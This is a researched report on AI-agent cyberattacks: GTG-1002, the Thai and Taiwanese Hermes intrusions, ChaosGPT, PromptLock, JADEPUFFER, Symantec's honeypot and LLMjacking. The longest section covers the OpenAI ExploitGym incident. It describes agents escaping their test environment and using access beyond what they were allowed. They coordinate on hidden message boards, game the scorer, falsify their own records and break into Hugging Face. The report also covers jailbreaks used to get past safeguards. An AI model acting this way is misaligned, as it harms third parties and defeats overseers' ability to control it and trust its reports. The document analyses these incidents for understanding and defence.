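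Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that these errors might explain the low success rate. They may have contributed, but large technology companies and government agencies are also hard targets, and Anthropic did not explain why the other attempts failed. The finding is also about models from September 2025. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign a year later seems to have intervened only a handful of times, although the job was simpler.

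### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. The wording also varies. The full report applies the figure to tactical work and the shorter post applies it to "the campaign", while Graham told the House committee that the group had automated about that share of the work "that previously required humans to do".

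Graham's version is the clearest, and it gets some support from Klein, who told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. If a single operator replaced such a team, the campaign would have needed 90% fewer people, but Anthropic has not published the number of operators. In Anthropic's two examples, the agents account for between 86% and 99% of the hours, depending on which ends of the time ranges are paired. Comparing hours overstates the agents' contribution, because an hour of scanning is worth less than an hour of a skilled hacker's judgement.

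All of these versions apparently leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". A group that reuses its framework against hundreds of targets can spread that work across all of them. GTG-1002 attacked about 30, so building the framework may have been a large part of its total effort.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Network scanners ran unattended for decades before language models, so if the estimate counts all the scanning as Claude's work, it overstates what the model added. Her objection seems right, and only a task-by-task breakdown would answer it.

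The first version of Anthropic's post described thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person typing commands couldn't keep up with that rate, but an ordinary script could, so speed alone is weak evidence of autonomy.

Others described the operation as less autonomous than Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" suggests. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* stresses that human hackers monitored the agents' work. Klein likewise told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

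### Criticism of the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray pointed out that without them, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist known as djnn complaining that little of the information was verifiable, and notes that Anthropic named none of the tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators in its own report on a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

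Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Graham repeated in his testimony that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners. This partly answers the complaint for defenders who received the indicators. It does not help outsiders check Anthropic's account, which still rests almost entirely on the company's own reading of its records.

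The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the techniques were familiar. It wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Graham told Congress that the company had seen no new methods of attack. The disagreement is about whether it matters that an agent can combine familiar tools with a few minutes of supervision. The ARTEX and PaperCut attacks of 2026, which other companies documented, suggest that it does. They also make Anthropic's description more plausible, though they can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

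Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Anthropic does have an interest in regulation, since it argues for government testing of models, as Graham did at the same hearing. But Meta had released models openly and had an opposing interest, and LeCun pointed to no error in the report when he made the accusation.

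The attribution to China has limited outside support. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He also mentioned the office hours and a pause that coincided with a Chinese holiday, but said he could not disclose all the evidence. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group in its entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and reported that independent agencies had not yet confirmed it.

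Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham testified that the group had invested significant resources in avoiding Anthropic's safeguards and detection, which counts against her theory. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the job and the group accepted the risk. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so the group may also have used other models that nobody was monitoring.

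### An agent without approval prompts in Thailand's finance ministry

A similar operation came to light in July 2026, this time from the attackers' own files. The primary account is *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io and the independent researcher Bob Diachenko. Between 9 and 13 July they found three open directories on a server in Hong Kong, with 585 files of attack code, stolen login details and agent logs. The operator was using Hermes, an open-source agent that the AI company Nous Research had released in February. The operator ran it in "YOLO" mode, which removes the prompts that ask a person to approve risky commands.

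The evidence for an intrusion is fairly strong. The files include the agent's output from a ministry machine and scripts written for internal systems that an outsider would not normally know about. The researchers found that the attackers had placed a webshell on one of the ministry's web servers. The researchers did not know how the attackers first got in, could not confirm that some other attack tools had worked, and saw no sign that data had left the network. They had only low-to-medium confidence that the operator was a Chinese speaker or knew the language well.

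The evidence about how much of the attack the AI carried out is weaker. Hunt.io and Diachenko write that Hermes largely drove the attack, but the five logs they describe cover only work after entry, when the agent looked for ways to gain higher privileges, listed files, and searched a directory of personnel records going back to 2012. Nobody can tell from those logs alone who launched the many other attack scripts on the server, or whether a person ran them by hand. Hunt.io also sells the service that found the directories.

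On 15 July, Thailand's computer emergency team acknowledged receiving the researchers' warning, but this does not confirm an intrusion. The ministry has not publicly acknowledged one and did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. AI Incident Database's *Government of Thailand* also lists the case, but it relies on Hunt.io's report and is not independent confirmation.

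The missing approval prompts don't show that the Thai operation was more autonomous than GTG-1002, because the two cases involve different kinds of approval. GTG-1002's operators approved the main stages of an attack and left the agents to carry out thousands of actions between approvals. The Thai operator gave up approval of single commands but may still have directed every stage. The logs contain instructions to search a particular directory, so a person was choosing at least some of the work.

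The same agent, Hermes, was soon used in a larger attack on Taiwanese government bodies. According to Tenable, the operation combined Hermes with another open-source agent, OpenClaw, and could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at once. It reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August 2026 without blaming a particular state. Amir Becker, an executive at the security company Dream Security, judged the attack's autonomy to be unprecedented for an attack on a government.

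## Criminal agents given a broad goal: from ChaosGPT to the agent Symantec captured

GTG-1002's operators gave Claude pieces of the work without telling it the campaign's aim, but other people have given an agent the aim itself. The first well-known attempt was a stunt in 2023, and by 2026 criminals were trying it to make money.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that turned OpenAI's language models into agents, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of the result. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* also lists spreading chaos and manipulating people among the agent's goals. The user ran it in "continuous mode", in which the agent was supposed to keep going until it had finished.

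Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. The only result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

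The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do anything worse. The lack of means matters more here. The agent could search the web, save files, post tweets and start other agents, and none of these leads to a nuclear weapon. Its goal was also so remote from anything it could do that it had no way to tell whether a tweet counted as progress. The newsletter added that agents of this kind struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. These limits of 2023 software are weak evidence about agents built on the models of 2026.

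### Ransomware 3.0 and the PromptLock confusion

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University gave a language model a much smaller malicious job, and the model did most of it. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. The team's version carried instructions in plain English and sent them to the model, which wrote the attack code while the program was running.

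The model first surveyed the computer and listed its files, then picked out the files that looked sensitive. Next it chose one or more of three attacks: copying the files out, encrypting them or destroying them. Finally it wrote a ransom note that referred to the victim's own files. After each piece of code ran, the model checked the result in a separate request and returned corrections if something had failed.

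The researchers fixed the order of the steps and the three possible attacks in advance. They assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine, and they left out spreading to other machines, evading security software, and negotiating and collecting the ransom. The model never saw the whole plan, only single tasks worded like legitimate requests. This design resembles GTG-1002's, in which code written by people held the overall aim and the model made decisions at set points.

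The team tested two OpenAI models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, in 30 simulated settings, ten for each of three kinds of victim. In each setting, they hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred.

| Simulated victim | Sensitive files found (smaller / larger model) | Attack the models chose | Runs in which the attack worked (smaller / larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
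| Personal computer | 78% / 83% | Copy the files out | 50% / 70% |
| Company server | 72% / 78% | Encrypt the files | 80% / 90% |
| Industrial controller | 38% / 48% | Destroy the files | 90% / 100% |

The models nearly always chose the attack that the researchers considered right for the victim. The one exception was a company server, where the smaller model chose to copy the files as well as encrypt them. Both models were worst at finding the important files on the industrial controller. Raz and colleagues suggest this is because tax returns and passwords are obviously sensitive, whereas a configuration file matters only to someone who knows what the machine does. That fits the view that physical sabotage requires knowledge of the equipment, though a destructive program can do plenty of damage with half the right files.

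The paper defines success at picking files as finding all ten, yet it reports 100% success for the larger model on the controller, where the model found only 48% of the files on average. Under that definition, the two figures can't both be right, and the percentage of files found is the safer one to use.

The larger model often refused to write code that read the contents of sensitive files, and that step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of its runs. The refusals didn't stop the attack, because the program went on to encrypt or destroy the files without reading them. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. It implemented the encryption correctly in only one of the eight runs in which its code worked at all. The attacker could usually have adjusted the decryption to fit the error, but in rare cases the files would have been unrecoverable.

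A run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimated would cost roughly $0.70 with GPT-5. They argue that this low cost would make small victims worth attacking, whereas ransomware gangs now prefer large ones that can pay millions. In one monitored run on a simulated server, the program caused few of the bursts of disk activity that defenders use to recognise ransomware, because it touched only a handful of files.

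Before the paper was widely known, the security company ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the university team had uploaded its own prototype. ESET had seen no attacks using it and already suspected it was a proof of concept. It updated its post on 3 September 2025 after the researchers got in touch. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside the laboratory.

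### JADEPUFFER: a ransom nobody could usefully pay

An attack on a real company in late June 2026 included the break-in and the move to a second machine, two steps that the New York team had left out. The cloud security company Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, and its director of threat research, Michael Clark, published the findings on 1 July (Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*).

The agent entered through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Langflow's makers had released a patch for the flaw more than a year earlier. The agent searched the server for passwords and access keys, then moved on to its real target, a live database server. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. When an administrator account it had created didn't work, it diagnosed the fault and sent a corrected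 version 31 seconds later.

Comments in the code ranked the victim's databases by return on effort, according to Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER*. Language models routinely add such comments, which people seldom write in disposable attack scripts. They are good evidence that a model wrote the code and fairly good evidence that it set the priorities. A person is unlikely to have typed the repair, which took 31 seconds, but could have been watching.

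Clark told CyberScoop that a person set up the servers behind the operation and chose the victim, although Express Computer wrote that nothing in the chain required a human to design, sequence or execute it. Somebody had probably also obtained the database's administrator password beforehand, because the agent logged in with it but had not found it on the victim's systems.

The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with an email address and a Bitcoin address. Paying would not have recovered the data. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it. The Bitcoin address was a well-known example from developers' documentation. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports Clark's view that this was either a coincidence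 or an invention of the model, since the address would have appeared often in its training data.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, blamed the operator. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, he described someone who let a model encrypt a system without making sure they had the keys or supplying a payment address, as an amateur might. He also objected that calling the agent JADEPUFFER hides the person who directed it. He seems right on both points, but the case also shows that an unskilled operator can now use an agent to do real damage to a working business system. The Decoder notes that neither the victim, the police nor another security company has confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

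### The agent Symantec captured

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy system for attracting and studying attackers. It imitated an AI model left open to the internet. An attacker's program treated it as real and sent it a complete set of working instructions, which Symantec described on 21 October.

According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the instructions told the model to search the internet for targets, break in through flaws in common web software, steal databases and login details, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. One mode, which the operators called "Skynet" after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, told the model to use its tools without asking permission and to continue for up to 100,000 steps. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon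 un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) adds that the agent's cycle included reinfecting systems it had already attacked. The request came with about 74 tools, some of them for controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Unlike GTG-1002, the operators did not hide their purpose from the model. They added a jailbreak, text meant to override a model's safeguards, which among other things presented the theft of secrets as ordinary programming work. The decoy was not a real commercial model, so its response does not show whether the jailbreak would have worked on one.

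The honeypot did not execute any of the attacker's tools. Symantec knows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but nobody has established that it did any of it to a real victim. The 100,000 steps are a limit the operators wrote into the instructions, and they may never have run the agent for even 1,000. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or victims, but also states that the criminals were "able to steal sensitive data", which the published evidence doesn't support. Most of the more than 127,000 requests the honeypot received were other people's scans, tests of stolen keys and similar probing, so the total doesn't measure this agent's activity.

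One sign suggests that the operators were doing more than writing prompts. A day after the instructions arrived, the model received a request from a different address to decode text that turned out to be a script for installing software that mines Monero, a cryptocurrency. The script was apparently meant for camera servers. Symantec saved it without running it.

Symantec's researchers found no new techniques. They thought the combination lowered the skill an attacker needs, because an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work". That is a fair description of the design, but the goal was less open than it sounds. The operators had already decided what kind of harm to do and how to make money from it, and they had listed the tools. The model would have decided which machines to attack, in what order, and with which tools. These orders were much more specific than ChaosGPT's, which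 would probably have made the agent more dangerous, because a program could do and check each part of the job.

### LLMjacking

The Symantec agent needed other people's AI models to run. LLMjacking is the use of stolen or unprotected access to someone else's language model. Sysdig says it coined the term in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

At first the thieves mostly wanted free use of the models or something to resell. That year the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to a cloud account as an experiment. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that about 40 days later, hijackers sent more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, most of them for sexual role-play chatbots. In June 2026 Sysdig reported an attacker using an exposed model to power an automated attack tool,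 though only in testing. Zenity Labs had already found three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One of them, Infobae reports, loaded an attack framework and directed it at a working French auction site.

Many models are open to this kind of use. Early in 2026, SentinelLabs and Censys counted 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models, according to Infobae. About half could use tools as well as produce text. Ollama requires no password by default, so an attacker needs no exploit to use such a server. But the models vary in quality, and an agent that takes whatever it finds may end up with one too weak to plan an attack.

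Mandiant's cases show that victims can face runaway cloud bills when stolen access leads to a paid account. In one of these cases, Help Net Security reports, a botnet made millions of calls to models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service's limits slowed them. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers.

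Some attackers may run up a victim's charges to do financial damage. The security company CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting" and distinguishes it from LLMjacking. An agent ordered to make the water company lose as much money as possible could use cost harvesting without attacking the pumps. CrowdStrike reports that cost harvesting was the most common technique for causing harm among those it observed in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. That ranking depends on guessing attackers' motives, though, since a thief reselling access and a saboteur can run up the same bill. The harm is also mostly limited to one company, which can cap its spending.

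LLMjacking also makes an agent less dependent on its operator's own account and money. Normally the operator opens and pays for an account with a model provider, which leaves a trail and lets the provider end the operation by closing the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. With stolen access, the provider would be closing a victim's account. A hundred thousand steps on a paid model could cost a great deal, but the owners of the hijacked models would have paid, so the operator of the agent Symantec captured would have had little financial reason to stop. Symantec thought the agent's tools for finding more leaked keys and open models suggested a design in which each compromise was "capable of funding the next".

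This is still some way from independence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the hijacked model did the planning, while the tool's own modules were to carry out the scanning and break-ins. Those modules presumably run on a machine the operator controls, and a defender who shut it down would stop the agent even if thousands of open models remained. Finding new models to do its planning is also a smaller achievement than copying the whole agent to new machines.

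### What a broad goal adds

In principle, a broad goal lets an agent choose its own victims. In the JADEPUFFER attack, a person chose the company and the agent chose among its databases. The agent Symantec captured had instructions that would have let it attack any machine with a suitable flaw, which requires speed more than judgement. Neither case shows an agent studying several organisations to find the one it could hurt most.

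The larger addition is turning access into money, which exploit_agent, as far as the public evidence shows, left to its operator. Selling stolen data requires a buyer, and collecting a ransom requires a victim who believes that paying will bring the data back. Cryptocurrency mining earns money without anyone's agreement, so it is probably the easiest method to leave to an agent. It earns little on a small machine such as a camera server, but the total from many machines could still be worthwhile because the attacker doesn't pay for the computing.

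Each extra stage also adds a chance to fail. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of the seven stages in the attack chain would get through the first four, up to the break-in, about 66% of the time and through all seven about 48% of the time. Real stages aren't independent, and an agent can retry, as JADEPUFFER's did after the failed login. But it can retry only when it notices the error, and the agent got no sign that the ransom note contained a useless address.

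Such failures hinder attackers more than they protect victims. JADEPUFFER's operator could hardly have earned a ransom from that attack, but the victim still lost the data. A more competent criminal would have kept the key, and the victim might have been able to pay to recover the data.

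## A narrow task that became an attack: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agent that Symantec captured was instructed to break into strangers' computers. In July 2026, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was running them in a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws.

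There are three first-hand accounts. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it, and a detailed timeline on 27 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. They work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

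### The test

ExploitGym is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring models. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent must write a working exploit and use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. So OpenAI set a narrow goal and chose the targets, as the operator of a narrow exploitation agent would.

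About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models have produced correct answers for at least about 70 tasks in ways the makers did not intend.

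### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their limits since May. On 12 May, in a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. It put the note in a shared service that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. On 13 May an agent used a leaked Hugging Face access key to look for the same file on Hugging Face. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet without permission, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed.

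On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The responders on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

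OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The 27 June responders had identified it, but the company failed to pass that information on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

### The attack

On 8 July the agents escaped the test environment again by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software around it. That evening an agent with an impossible task asked for help on a new message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part.

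On 10 July an agent found working login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day the agents discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. This gave them a way in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part.

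In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to the timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

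By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They collected login details for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also copied four private code repositories and some private benchmark data. One agent altered a private repository and proposed the change, but the change never reached a live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. When it published that finding, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data.

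The agents also took over a test application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

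### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts linked several weak signals as parts of one intrusion. Its investigators then tried to study the attack log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them, because a request full of attack commands looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what they would normally expect to take days.

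At that point Hugging Face wrongly thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one. The company reported the incident to the police, and nothing in its public account suggests that it suspected a test had gone wrong.

OpenAI read about the breach in Hugging Face's post and contacted the company the next day, 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside their own network, where agents had been expanding their access since the attack. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have made the connection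 soon.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely, and the same monitoring may miss a different attack.

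### Three explanations of what the agents were after

The three accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass the test. They differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

| Account | What the agents wanted | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The benchmark's reference solutions | Logs of the agents' actions | It had to infer the motive |
| OpenAI | Solutions to tasks that the agents would not give up on | Records of training and testing, including chains of thought | The company was explaining its own failure |
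| Wijk and colleagues | Clues to how the automatic scorer worked | About 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board | AI agents did most of the reading |

Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Willison had given much the same explanation on his weblog on 22 July 2026, writing that the model broke in to steal the answers.

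OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. It treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The report emphasizes the agents' persistence. They rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed there.

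Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They concluded that a flag alone would not pass, and that a scorer reading their transcripts would disqualify them for having seen the flag too early. So they looked for a way to make a fake success look real. Records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face might have shown them how the scorer decided.

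This third explanation fits the timing best. The agents could generate flags by 9 July, a day before they found the Hugging Face credentials, so they had little reason to steal answers. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no genuine solution to steal. OpenAI's shorter post supports this explanation more than its technical report does. The post says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. Motives probably varied among the 700 agents, though, and the one that broke into the Modal application was looking for solved tasks.

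The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. An agent that only submitted its flag would have passed.

The third account also warrants caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow date range. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They did not notice it lying but could not rule this out. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

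The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Keeping benchmark solutions off the internet would help against agents that want to steal answers, but it would do little about agents that already have the answer and are trying to satisfy a scorer they have misunderstood. A legitimate way to report that a task is broken seems more useful for those agents, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when they encounter a broken task.

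### From one flag to a company's network

The agents reached Hugging Face through a series of instrumental goals. An agent that could not exploit its target wanted other versions of the software or online instructions, so it needed internet access. The package service was one of the few things it could reach, and there it found other agents. With hundreds of agents working together, it became practical to look for a cheat that would work on every task. To find one, they needed information about the scorer, and they went looking for it at Hugging Face, where each new level of access gave them more places to search.

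Each step made some sense given the one before it, but by the end the work had little to do with the original task. One agent noted that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing by running risky experiments that might help the others. Agents acting as recruiters sought out those that were almost out of time and pressed them to volunteer.

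OpenAI set the first goal, and then agents began setting goals for each other. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Another agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system because its task covered only the test target. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorization and continued.

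OpenAI traces some of this to training. It had taught the models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to channels it had not approved. It also found cases in which training had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Such behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

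When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. These were preliminary experiments by the company itself, and the result may not hold for other tasks. It is consistent with the point that a model's danger depends on its scaffold. The result is less reassuring about criminals, who write their own instructions and would not include OpenAI's.

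### Whether "malicious" describes it

OpenAI wanted to measure its models, and the agents were trying to get a passing score. Neither goal was malicious, and none of the three investigations describes an agent that set out to hurt Hugging Face or profit from its data.

Some of the agents' conduct is harder to excuse. Many recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope or unethical, but joined anyway because they thought the research would help their peers. The agent that proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code used stolen credentials and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues call this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of the technique. As far as the investigators could tell, these tricks were meant to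 fool the automatic scorer, not people.

Other agents refused to take part. One described the break-in as "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals show that the same kind of model, looking at the same message board, could recognise the problem and act on it, though most of the agents that saw the board during the attack did not.

So the word describes some of the agents' acts better than their aim. The aim made little difference to Hugging Face at first, since the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials either way. But it probably limited the damage. The agents had no use for ransom or sabotage, and they lost interest partly because their access gave them no information about the scorer. A thief with the same access to a company that distributes software to so many others could have done far more damage.

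The incident also goes further than the JADEPUFFER and Symantec cases in that OpenAI's agents picked out a particular company because they had reasoned that it might hold what they needed. The agents had a narrow task, but they showed the kind of judgement a broad-goal agent would need.

### Loss of control and other test incidents

A month before the attack, Bollinger and colleagues had written that there were no confirmed real cases of loss of control. Whether this incident counts as one depends on how strictly the term is defined. OpenAI could still stop the agents, and it shut down the ExploitGym runs soon after it understood what was happening. But for most of July it did not know it needed to. Its repairs of 5 and 6 July held for about two days before agents found another way out. The incident comes close to Bollinger and colleagues' second threat model, a legitimate deployment that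 nobody checks closely enough. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

Similar cases have been reported. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's lawyers allege that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and they link to an incident report on cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, but he is defending his employer, and the problem may be much more severe at some laboratories than at others. Comparison is difficult because none of the other message boards that Wijk and colleagues mention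 has been publicly investigated in as much detail as the Hugging Face incident.

### California's lawsuit

American states began asking questions in August. City & State PA (2026) reported that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states calling for more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", when the main model was for internal research only. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

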